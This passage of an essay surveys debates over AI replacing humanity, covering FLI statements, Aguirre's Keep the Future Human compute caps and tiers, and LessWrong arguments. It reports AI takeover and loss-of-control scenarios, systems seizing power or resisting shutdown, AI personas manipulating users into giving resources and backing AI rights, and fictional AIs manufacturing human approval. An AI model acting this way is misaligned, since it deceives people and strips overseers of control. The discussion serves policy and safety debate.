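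| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | 908 people and 313 organisations | 33 principles, including human control, off-switches and no legal personhood for AI | The same two conditions for superintelligence; no end date for the other principles | On principle, as far as AI successors go |

Both totals for the Statement on Superintelligence come from FLI. The lower one is on the statement's own site and includes 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The higher one is in FLI's index of open letters. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

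### From human control to "replace us"

The Asilomar principles give no sign that AI successors were a live dispute, although Tegmark had heard both Page and Sutton defend them two years earlier. The closest principle, on human control, is that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. It requires human choice but does not limit how much people may hand over. A successionist could even accept the part about objectives, by making a worthy successor the objective. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), which explained the principle for FLI, opened with the examples of Google Maps and a self-driving car that picks your destination.

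The principles also allow superintelligence, provided it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits all humanity. They list what legal and ethical status AI should have as a research question. In 2017, then, FLI was asking for a say in what happened next and had not ruled out AI systems one day having rights.

The pause letter is blunter. Its signatories ask whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This is one of four questions in a row, though many people remember it as a declaration against replacement. The others concern propaganda, jobs and loss of control. The signatories then write that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that people should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive. Page was confident of that. He would have disliked the letter,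 but he would have disagreed with it about the facts and about who should decide.

Even so, the question is plainly meant to alarm readers about minds that outsmart and outnumber people, even if those minds are pleasant. A bare warning about extinction cannot do that. The wording is some evidence against the charge, though much weaker evidence than an explicit "no" would be.

A footnote to the letter is relevant to Gebru and Torres's claim that the drive to build AGI descends from eugenics. To show that society can halt a dangerous technology, FLI cites human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous to study them), and eugenics. An organisation that wanted engineered posthumans probably wouldn't choose those examples. However, the examples don't commit anyone to a permanent ban, and Gebru and Torres's argument is more about the people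 building AGI than the people asking them to stop.

### Extinction without replacement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement contains no phrase like "replace us". It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which kill people without leaving a successor, so a casual reader will picture everyone dead and the planet empty. But the statement doesn't specify whose extinction it means, so Altman could sign it without retracting his view in *The Merge* that merging with machines was probably the best case.

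Replacement and extinction can each happen without the other. AI could push people out of every position that matters while leaving them alive, or a pathogen designed with AI could kill everyone and put nothing in their place. A person may fear one of these outcomes and not the other, and the Center's sentence does not distinguish them. The Center says it kept the statement short to "open up discussion" of severe risks that experts found hard to voice. The statement did that, but it was never meant to settle whether AI should replace humans.

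### A prohibition with two conditions

In the Statement on Superintelligence, FLI returned to something closer to the pause letter, but with a much stronger demand. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would not be lifted before scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A short preface mentions obsolescence, disempowerment and potential extinction among the reasons for concern.

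The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary for ending the prohibition, but not sufficient. A signatory can therefore want superintelligence as soon as the conditions hold, or want the prohibition to last forever. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes people of both sorts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". His colleague Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Prince Harry came closest to addressing replacement when he said, "The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it."

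The word "controllably" rules out building a successor in Faggella's sense, because an AI that people can still control is not yet deciding the future. But the condition applies only to building superintelligence. Once people had a controllable one, the text would not prohibit them from handing over control the next day. Control also would not prevent Critch's slower disaster, in which obedient machines serve owners who don't mind if everyone else dies out.

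The statement makes strong public buy-in its consent condition but does not specify which country's public counts, how large a majority is "strong", or whether a vote in 2030 could bind people born in 2060. In a poll of Americans that FLI released with the statement, 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count everyone with no opinion as an opponent. FLI needs a stricter way of measuring public consent if it is going to rest the prohibition on it.

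### The 2026 declaration

The Pro-Human Declaration is the first of FLI's joint texts to mention successionists. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. As the last stage, it warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." The signatories hold instead that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse".

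Most of the replacement described in the document is at work and at home. The newspaper Dawn describes the "race to replace" as an attempt to build superintelligence that "can replace every human job". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement about labour rights and collective bargaining. Someone can want to protect every American job without having an opinion about digital minds in the distant future.

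Several of the principles nevertheless rule out any AI successor, even a good one. The control principle repeats the Asilomar wording about choosing "how and whether to delegate", but adds "Humanity must remain in control" before it. Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and must not replicate themselves or resist being shut down. AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". People could still delegate a great deal under these rules, but they would have to be able to take it back, which means the AI would not have replaced them. On a natural reading, even a permanent handover that everybody voted for would break the rule on irreversible limits.

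The clause on personhood goes furthest. It rules out legal personhood for AI systems and adds that companies "should not" design systems that deserve it. Faggella's worthy successor has great moral value by definition, and it is hard to see how such a being could fail to deserve personhood. The signatories therefore object to creating one at all, and they attach no end date, safety test or public vote to the objection. "Humanity" probably has its ordinary meaning here, since the document also raises concerns about childhood, family and faith.

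The declaration still has two gaps. Its preamble deplores "altering" humanity, but none of its 33 principles restricts genetic enhancement, brain implants or uploading, which leaves open a gradual transition to posthumans. It also allows superintelligence on the same two conditions as the 2025 statement. Allowing it is consistent with permanent human control, but requires people to trust that they can stay in charge of something that outthinks them at nearly everything.

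It is also unclear how much of this opposition comes from AI safety advocates, the people accused of being anti-human. Some of the firmest language may have come from allies who never belonged to the movement. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". But two of the AI safety movement's best-known figures, Bengio and Russell, also signed.

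FLI reports strong public support for the declaration. Its *New Poll* (2026) offered 1,004 likely American voters pairs of opposing statements. 80% preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. This result is unsurprising because the choice was between oversight and speed. A voter who likes oversight may or may not object to humans being replaced by a wise and gentle successor a century from now.

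### What a signature is worth

People sign joint statements for reasons that have little to do with the far future. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed the pause letter on its first day. He told Shani Murray, who was writing for the university, that he doubted a worldwide pause was possible but thought the letter was useful "for raising awareness". Musk also signed, and then founded xAI. In a later interview, quoted in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, he predicted that "almost all intelligence will be digital", with biological intelligence as a backstop. He was making a forecast and may regret what he predicts, but it would have been wrong to infer from his signature that he was determined to keep digital minds from outnumbering people.

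An organiser who wants both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to sign a statement has to leave out anything either would reject. The first things to cut are questions about digital minds and posthuman descendants, because they divide people and no legislator is asking about them. So if a 30-word statement doesn't mention worthy successors, that tells you almost nothing about what its signatories think of the idea. The same omission would be suspicious in a long essay against replacement, because an essayist such as Aguirre chooses every word and has room to address the awkward case, and readers can hold him to what he wrote.

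Joint texts are better evidence about the people who publish them. FLI says that its policy team and board decide its positions, and the board consists of the five founders. Over nine years they went from asking what legal status AI should have to opposing any AI that would deserve legal status. The latest text is the strictest, and it came after Torres had begun to make the accusation, so a critic could attribute the change to embarrassment or to a concession to conservative allies. However, the pause letter shows that at least the worry about being replaced predates 2026.

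### Tegmark's own view

Tegmark has discussed the favourable case under his own name. *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised for FLI. In two of them, AI replaces humans. The "Conquerors" get rid of people because they see them as a threat or a nuisance. The "Descendants" give people "a graceful exit", so that people feel like proud parents of a cleverer child. In two others, which Tegmark calls utopias, ordinary humans live in peace beside cyborgs, uploaded minds and, in one of the two, superintelligences. Including a future in the list does not imply endorsement, and FLI used the list to ask readers which future they wanted.

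The Descendants are the closest the book comes to a worthy successor. In Conn's summary, the AIs are responsible for "making us view them" as worthy, so they may have manufactured our approval. SuperSummary's study guide to the book adds that these kindly machines kill nobody but do not permit people to have children. The result would still be terminal extinction, and it would fail a serious test of consent because the successors would impose the ban even on people who wanted children.

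His objections in those years were mostly about consciousness. IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* reports that the worst future he could imagine was one in which humanity dies out and highly intelligent AI without any consciousness takes its place. He raised the same objection to uploading. In Axios' *Life's third act* (2017), he asks what the point would be of moving into a robot that talks and acts like you if it is "a mere unconscious zombie", and suggests that this would amount to suicide. Both remarks oppose an unconscious successor and imply that a conscious one would be less terrible, but not that it would be acceptable.

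In his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Max Tegmark responded to people who find human replacement acceptable. He said some of his colleagues are fine with AI taking over as long as the AIs are "our worthy descendants". He asked how anyone would know that the machines had really adopted humanity's best values and were not tricking people into seeing them as human. He also argued that people who don't want human extinction should have a say. The doubt about values is a strong argument against rushing to build a successor, since a machine built to seem worthy would pass any test based on how it seemed. But a reliable test of machine minds and a fair way of asking everyone could in theory meet both objections. The declaration his institute published in 2026 would forbid building such a successor even then.

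## What does Keep the Future Human argue, and does it rule out a successor for good?

A year before FLI published that declaration, its chief executive made a much longer case against AI successors, but unlike the declaration, it did not rule them out for good. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to close what he calls the gates to AGI and superintelligence, and companies to build AI tools instead. He wrote the essay in his own name, though he describes it as compatible with FLI's official position. The essay's website opens with the sentence "We must not build AI to replace humans." Further down is the statement that highly intelligent, general and autonomous systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure", so the objection to building them would lapse once someone could give that guarantee.

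### How AGI would come to replace people

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI, because people differ enormously in every skill and no machine has the same mix of strengths as a person. He prefers to define it by autonomy (acting independently), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). Full AGI would combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, so it would resemble a team of the best specialists more than any single person. Superintelligence would outperform such teams.

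Many systems have one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that job and can't do any other. GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, could attempt almost any task but did little without instructions. According to Aguirre, only humans combine all three properties to a high degree, so a machine that did could replace a person instead of helping them. He thinks the companies want this. Labour costs make up a substantial share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and AGI could "directly, one-for-one, replace workers".

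He then explains how people could lose control without anybody wanting to give it up. Students already use AI for their assignments because their classmates do. Suppose a chief executive's competitors all take advice from AGI, so she gets one too. Its advice is consistently good, although she can't follow its reasoning. If she overrules it, she falls behind, so her job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". A military commander facing an enemy with AI-assisted command is under the same pressure. Once enough people have given in, nobody is really in charge, and the AI systems are as hard to switch off as the internet or capitalism.

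Aguirre calls this the "much more positive version", because the AI is useful and people hand over their decisions willingly. In the worse version, AI systems take power for themselves, since power helps with almost any goal. He expects a mixture of the two.

The argument about competition is important because it doesn't require the AI to be hostile, badly aligned or unconscious. Tegmark's early objections were mostly to an unconscious successor and wouldn't have applied to a conscious one. Aguirre says AGI may not need sentience, but his argument would be the same if AGI were sentient.

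### From what people do to what they are

In the last chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre distinguishes two kinds of replacement. Even in the best outcome, he writes, machines would think, plan, decide and create for people, who would live like spoiled children. He finds it more than plausible that machines would also replace people "in what we are", as the species that builds civilization and shapes the future. He compares this to the fate of the Neanderthals, who died out some 40,000 years ago, at least partly because of modern humans.

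The second kind of replacement could happen without anyone dying. Aguirre describes people by the role they play, and they could lose that role while remaining healthy and numerous. His comparison with the Neanderthals suggests that he expects worse, but his argument about competition supports only a loss of control.

Aguirre tells the story of the Neanderthals as a warning, from the point of view of the species that disappeared. A successionist could tell it as a success, in which a cleverer and presumably conscious species took over and went on to invent science. Aguirre also writes that a "replacement species" might treat people well or badly, but that either way "the future would belong to it, not us". This suggests that he objects even to a successor that would treat people well.

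Aguirre's wording also counts in his favour. Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" would include an AI successor, but Aguirre calls such an AI a second species and warns of the "irrelevance or cessation of the human species". The first premise of Torres's argument, about people who count posthumans as human, therefore does not apply to Keep the Future Human.

He is less clear about changing humans themselves. He lists human bioengineering and eugenics among the things humanity has set limits on. But he describes human upgrades and mind uploading as technologies with potentially huge upsides and immense risks, which would be incredibly difficult to manage if they arrived tomorrow. That is a reason to delay them, but he doesn't rule them out.

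### Tools instead of a successor

Aguirre's alternative depends on the claim that people can have "amazing AI tools without building a successor species". Russell, who endorsed the essay, summarised Aguirre as arguing that AGI is suicidal, that people are building it for its benefits, and that they can have those benefits without it.

Aguirre uses "tool" to mean AI that people can control and that is not highly general, highly intelligent and highly autonomous all at once. He argues that people should make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, its developer should state the probability of failure and justify the figure, as aircraft makers do. Ideally the developer would prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can currently write such proofs only for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre also suggests combining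 several limited systems so that people can monitor how they work together and no single component comes close to AGI.

The best evidence for his claim is that some of the most useful AI is narrow. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, so it can give them better tools instead of building artificial scientists. He accepts that cures for diseases, and "immortality", would take longer to arrive, and calls this a real drawback. But he says that if AGI has some benefit that tools can't provide, people can wait until it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy it. The exceptions are presumably people who die while waiting, so readers' age and health may affect how persuasive they find this argument.

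Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that improving a system in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He asks whether people could manage powerful tools and answers, "a clear...maybe".

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who endorsed the essay, spoke to successionists at Faggella's symposium on worthy successors. He told them that "there is an option out there where AI is just a tool", Sigal Samuel reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

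### The limits in figures

Aguirre proposes to enforce the boundary mainly by limiting computation, measured in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Companies would have to report any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train or runs at more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. The law would prohibit any model that takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train or runs at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. As of March 2025, he believed nobody had trained a model that large.

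Liability would cover dangerous systems below the caps. Developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. All the companies involved would share this liability. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a company to stop. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

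Finally, regulators would sort systems into five tiers. In the table, "strong" intelligence means matching human experts. Aguirre does not assign each system to a tier, so the examples follow from his definitions.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Siri |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), depending on risk and use | AlphaFold, GPT-4 |
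| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits | MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A national authority's approval of the safety plan | A guarantee of bounded risk, a permanent kill switch, and alignment with human values | None in March 2025 |
| RT-4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | None in March 2025 |

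GPT-4 falls well within the limits. Training it took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice the reporting threshold and a fiftieth of the cap. Running it at the speed of human thought takes about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly 1/33,000 of the cap for running a model. Aguirre counts it as general but neither highly autonomous nor expert, which puts it in RT-1. Its developer would report the figures, perhaps write a safety case, and face only ordinary liability.

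An AI that could run a company by itself, with expert skill in every department, would be illegal if it took 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, which is three times the cap. If its makers then found a more efficient method and trained an equally capable system with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the new system would be below the cap and fall into RT-3. It would be very hard to get approved, and its makers would face strict liability unless they could show it was safe, but it would not be prohibited.

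The two systems do the same things, and either could replace the whole staff. Aguirre writes that "we must not build AGI", and describes his measures as a prohibition on full AGI as well as superintelligence. But the tiers amount to a milder policy that bans very large models and requires a strict licence for AGI below that size. He hopes liability will make companies give up on AGI "until and unless" they can make it safe and controllable.

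### Who could reopen the gates?

Aguirre addresses this question several times and gives different answers. In one passage he imagines choosing "not to supplant humanity by machines – at least for a while!" The table lists what he would allow later.

| Where in the essay | What might follow | Who would decide | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | AI systems less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors" | "Humanity as a whole" | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern |
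| Section on the longer term | Controllable AGI, or machines running the world | People everywhere, after an inclusive global discussion | Deep understanding of AI; for machine rule, people must also believe the machines would do a better job and treat them well |
| Last chapter | Going "further" than human-level AI | "We", after a global dialogue | Strong safety guarantees |
| Safety tiers | AGI below the caps | A national authority | The RT-3 requirements |
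| Plan for an international agreement | Higher caps | An international agency and the governments that signed | The change is safe and advisable, for example because developers can prove their systems safe |
| Plan for a first American pause | Training above the cap | The US government | Other countries refuse to take similar steps |

Keep the Future Human does not rule out a successor for good. Discussing the longer term, Aguirre writes that people "may decide that running the world is better left to the machines". He neither recommends this nor calls it wrong, and he treats it as a choice that humanity is entitled to make. The essay therefore opposes replacement only when humanity hasn't consented to it. That includes replacement by a benevolent successor, which Aguirre wouldn't let a company impose.

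Aguirre does place one limit on what people might choose. The machines would have to "treat us well", so people would still have to exist. He leaves open the possibility that humans stop governing, but not that they die out and leave conscious digital minds behind. This would not satisfy Torres, whose test excludes beings that marginalise *Homo sapiens* as well as those that replace it, but it does answer the cruder accusation that Aguirre would accept the end of the species.

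The essay's account of consent is its weakest part. Aguirre calls the decision "momentous and irreversible" and wants humanity as a whole to make it, but he doesn't propose a vote, a majority or any other way of finding out what humanity wants. Under his detailed plans, a regulator or a handful of governments would decide. The plan for an American pause could let the pause end simply because China refused to adopt one. Aguirre discussed the essay for more than an hour on the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, but the part headed "How do we decide if we want AGI?" lasts under three minutes.

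FLI's 2026 declaration is stricter on this point, since it opposes AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency". Aguirre may have changed his mind or accepted firmer wording for the sake of the coalition.

### If control is impossible

Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, implies that one of these ways of reopening the gates is much less likely. He defines meaningful human control over an AI as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control is essentially unattainable with superintelligence, because people would be competing against something faster and more strategic than they are, and would lose regardless of the constraints they started with.

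He also argues that perfect alignment would not solve the problem. In the earlier essay, he illustrated this by comparing a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws could require it to do what the fern wants, but a fern can't follow what a company does, let alone direct it. The analogy is persuasive about speed and complexity, but it probably exaggerates, because people, unlike ferns, have wishes and can express them.

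The practical lesson, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that advanced AI will "more and more absorb power" instead of giving it to the user as a tool would. Aguirre concludes that racing to build it is self-defeating. This argument is aimed at governments and companies that want superintelligence for the advantage it would bring, and gives them a selfish reason to stop. It gives no such reason to a successionist like Page, who, as Tegmark describes him, wanted digital minds to be free and so could have agreed that nobody would control them.

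If Aguirre is right, nobody can make superintelligence controllable, so a prohibition that lasts until someone does would never end. People could then have superintelligence only by knowingly giving up control. In the first essay, he still had a little hope that someone might build a general intelligence by entirely different methods and prove it safe.

### Two other manifestos, and a plan with a date

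In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues make a general case that the race to AGI could cause human extinction. They blame the race on "ideologically motivated individuals", and they clearly regard the faction that wants AI to supersede humans as opponents. But the ideology they tell readers to resist is the belief that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first, and their main fear is of machines "indifferent to our fate". That objection wouldn't apply to a machine that cared about people. They also hope for institutions "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly", which suggests they want to delay the technology more than renounce it. On this evidence, they oppose a bad successor, and their hostility to the faction isn't an argument against a good one.

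*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan that Aguirre endorses as a more centralised alternative to his own, though he thinks it would take more political will. Andrea Miotti presented it on Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as the director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. He also wrote *The Compendium* with Leahy and others, so the two manifestos are not independent of each other. Under the plan, countries would first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and finally develop "transformative AI under human control".

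Miotti and his co-authors still require human control after the 20 years are over, a period that would be far too short for Torres's test. Their vision of the future includes longer lives and travel through the cosmos, and it "requires us to be in control of that which we create, including AI". They make no provision for a vote to let machines run the world, so their goal is in one way stricter than Aguirre's. But they don't say whether giving up control would be wrong or only dangerous, and someone who thought it only dangerous might change their mind once it was safe.

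Other safety advocates expect superintelligence to arrive and want to choose when. Six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment, distributing power widely and keeping the process reversible. Delay "gives society more time to prepare", Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026). Such a plan might still keep people in charge afterwards, but Aguirre's refusal to set a date looks like a substantial commitment by comparison.

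### Could anyone enforce the limits?

Keep the Future Human argues that governments could enforce its proposed rules through AI chips. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those used for AI, and only a few firms design them. Governments could therefore regulate a handful of companies instead of every programmer in the world. The chips could also enforce some of the rules automatically, much as a stolen phone can lock itself. They could stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence, and refuse to connect to unapproved chips. Their response time to a signal could also show roughly where they are, since no signal travels faster than light.

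Rival governments would still have to trust the result. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would inspect each other's data centres, and each country would know where at least 98.5% of the other's chips were, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. By Aguirre's rough figures, about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be enough to reach his cap on running a model. A country with seven million H100s could hide that many in the remaining 1.5%, though it would also have to connect and power them in secret.

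Better software is a bigger problem, and Aguirre acknowledges it. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, the computation needed would fall almost a hundredfold in five years. A model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would then need only 10<sup>25</sup>, a level at which his rules currently require only a report. The agency could keep lowering the caps, but as chips also get faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single processors. He expects regulators might then have to judge systems by their abilities or risks, which is much harder than counting operations.

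Nobody knows whether 10<sup>27</sup> is the right cap, and Aguirre says that a higher or lower one might be justified. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a driver who can't see the edge should brake early. This is a good reason to set the cap too low rather than too high, but it doesn't help persuade people who doubt that the danger exists.

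That makes political will the main obstacle. Aguirre writes that at least the United States and China would each have to decide independently that they did not want superintelligence, and he admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* starts with national laws, which are meant to build pressure for a treaty. If the two governments did agree, the chip supply makes Aguirre's limits look workable for some years, but not for ever. An advocate who wanted to rule out a successor permanently would therefore need more than caps on computation.

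### Would tools replace people anyway?

Aguirre concedes much of this objection. He writes that if the gates were closed, AI agents would completely take over far fewer jobs, but that "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years". He recommends some form of universal basic income or assets, payments to the people whose data trains AI, and more respect and reward for work that is hard to automate. He cites research by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, who found that automating parts of jobs raises productivity and wages up to a point, after which machines replace workers entirely and wages collapse. The gates are meant to stop automation before it reaches that point.

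The limits in *Keep the Future Human* don't obviously prevent companies from replacing workers with AI. Aguirre wants to keep general AI at "approximately human level", but AI at that level could still replace a worker if it were cheaper and good enough at the job. None of the five tiers limits how many people a company may replace. A safety case has to show that the risk of major harm is low, but mass redundancy may not count as major harm.

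His own argument about competition also applies to tools. A chief executive can come to rely on a system that is no smarter than her staff if it works much faster, and the proposed cap on the computation used to run a system would permit thousands of times what GPT-4 needs to work at human speed. The student in his example feels this pressure from AI that is well within the proposed limits.

Tools leave people better able to change their minds than a successor would. If a tool has no goals of its own and a reliable off-switch, voters can tax its owners, restrict its use or take it into public ownership, and Aguirre discusses such measures. Voters could do none of this to a successor. But somebody has to want to use the off-switch, and in Critch's scenario of industrial dehumanization, the owners don't. Narrow machines could do most of the work in the mines and factories he describes, and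 many of them could be trained without a licence.

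## Which safety writers reject AI successors outright, and on what grounds?

Aguirre would let people hand the world over to machines if they decided to after a global discussion. Several other writers refuse a successor more firmly, though very few of them rule out every successor forever. They have mostly made their case in short essays on LessWrong, the rationalist movement's main forum, where readers who share their fear of AI have attacked the arguments nearly as hard as a successionist would. Some of these writers appeal to loyalty to one's own kind, and some ask who could be entitled to make such a decision. Others argue that nobody knows what would be lost, or that the case for a successor depends on a mistaken idea of value.

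### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, gives the plainest refusal in *Why I am not a successionist*. When she objects to AI successors, people usually ask why she thinks that only biological humans can have value. She replies that this misses the point, and agrees that such a definition of value would be hard to justify. Her objection is about whom she cares for. It runs roughly as follows:

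1. She prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier.
2. She has the same kind of preference for human beings in general, and thinks biology gave it to her.
3. Successionists want her to choose a future without humans because the successors would be better.
4. But she never preferred humans because they were the best beings available, so a better being gives her no reason to stop.

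Musk's objection to Page and Tegmark's early objections would not apply to a good enough successor. Panickssery rejects AI successors even if they are better than people. Altman took a similar position in his 2015 blog post.

In the discussion under her essay, Panickssery explained that she doesn't expect other people to share her attachments, since it would be odd to ask them to prefer her family to their own. She does expect them to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and that they want the species to exist. She is also suspicious of alignment, at least if it means building an AI that does "the right thing", because her wish to have descendants may have nothing to do with what is morally right, and a perfectly moral AI might not respect it.

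One reader objected that people have many hardwired preferences, including a desire to hurt anyone who opposes them, and work hard to suppress some of these. So biology may explain why Panickssery prefers humans without showing that she should continue to. A second reader thought the comparison unfair, because the urge to hurt opponents interferes with other things people want and a preference for humans doesn't. The first reader replied that it does for anyone who also values happiness wherever it occurs or a wide variety of minds, since keeping the world for humans would mean less of either.

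The objection is right about biology, but it does little to weaken Panickssery's position. She has evidently thought about the preference and decided to keep it, as most people do with love for their families. Even her critic was not a successionist, and would want to meet a successor first and feel the joy that comes from watching a child play and learn.

A parent may feed her own child first, but loyalty doesn't entitle her to steal the neighbour's food. Another reader argued that refusing to build an AI successor takes nothing from anyone, because an unbuilt AI has no wish to exist. Philosophers call the underlying view the procreation asymmetry, the view that it can be wrong to create someone who will be miserable but isn't wrong to leave a happy person uncreated. Critics in the same thread found this too convenient, since the AIs would be glad to exist if somebody made them.

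Even if the asymmetry is correct, it applies only until someone builds a conscious AI. After that, the AI has interests of its own, and its makers are no longer just choosing whom to create. FLI's declaration addresses this with a rule that companies should not design AI that deserves personhood, but Panickssery's essay has no such rule.

A preference for humans also gives people who don't share it no reason to reject AI successors. Under a later essay against successionism, one commenter said they felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs. Someone asked whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot. The commenter replied that they wouldn't have children in any case, because other work, "including robots", appealed to them more.

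Panickssery would make a large exception if human extinction were nearly inevitable, in which case she thinks it is worth trying to build a worthy successor. She doesn't think extinction is that likely, because she considers the existential risk from AI low in absolute terms. Her refusal is about as firm as any on record, but it is an awkward example of safety advocates' opposition. She is not one of the people warning that AI will probably kill everyone, and she wrote partly because she believes many safety researchers would accept replacement.

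### Who is entitled to decide?

Kulveit devotes most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* to the question of why successionism spreads. In an appendix he lists some "counter-memes", short arguments that he considers both true and likely to catch on. The one about legitimacy goes like this:

1. Most people want their children to inherit the future.
2. AI succession would deny them this.
3. Its supporters would therefore mainly have to use force or trickery.
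4. Neither makes it right.

He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live after them. He also thinks it would betray earlier generations, who struggled and suffered to get humanity this far and would not have wanted it to die out.

Kulveit cites no survey for the first premise, though few people would dispute it. The third premise is more doubtful. One LessWrong commenter imagined a person who has known "Claude 17", a future version of Anthropic's AI model, long enough to find it more compassionate and intelligent than themselves or any child they might have. That person decides to have no children and let the AI carry on as their descendant. If everyone did the same, *Homo sapiens* would die out without coercion.

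Kulveit would probably suspect that people who love Claude 17 had been manipulated. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. Nobody would conclude that this model had made progress in moral philosophy, and later models will be better at persuasion, so people's love for Claude 17 might only reflect its skill at winning affection. That worry is reasonable, but it makes valid consent very hard to obtain, because any future humanity that considers a handover will have lived with persuasive AI for a long time and will need some way of knowing that its opinion is its own.

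Kulveit doesn't rule out a handover. "Maybe some future version of humanity will want to do some handover," he writes. He thinks people should improve themselves first, because biological humans could become much smarter and wiser, and humanity as a whole has even more room to improve. A handover chosen after that, on reflection, would in his view be very different from losing the world to competition that nobody controls. Like Aguirre, he therefore opposes replacement without consent, although he also calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous" and says they give moral cover to evil.

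Kulveit's allowance for "some handover" once humanity is wise is hard to reconcile with his argument about ancestors. If going extinct betrays them, it would still betray them after humanity had become wise. He might answer that letting machines govern differs from dying out, and "some handover" is vague enough to mean only the first. On that reading, it would be acceptable for a wise humanity to give up control but not to go extinct.

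One reader thought he had conceded too much, because a successionist can agree that now is too early and start preparing for later, and because a future humanity might want almost anything. This reader pointed out that most people who reject successors aren't waiting for humans to get smarter. Even if someone proved that human intelligence had a ceiling and that humanity had reached it, most people would still not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered. That is convincing as an account of what people feel, and it is much closer to Panickssery's reason than to Kulveit's.

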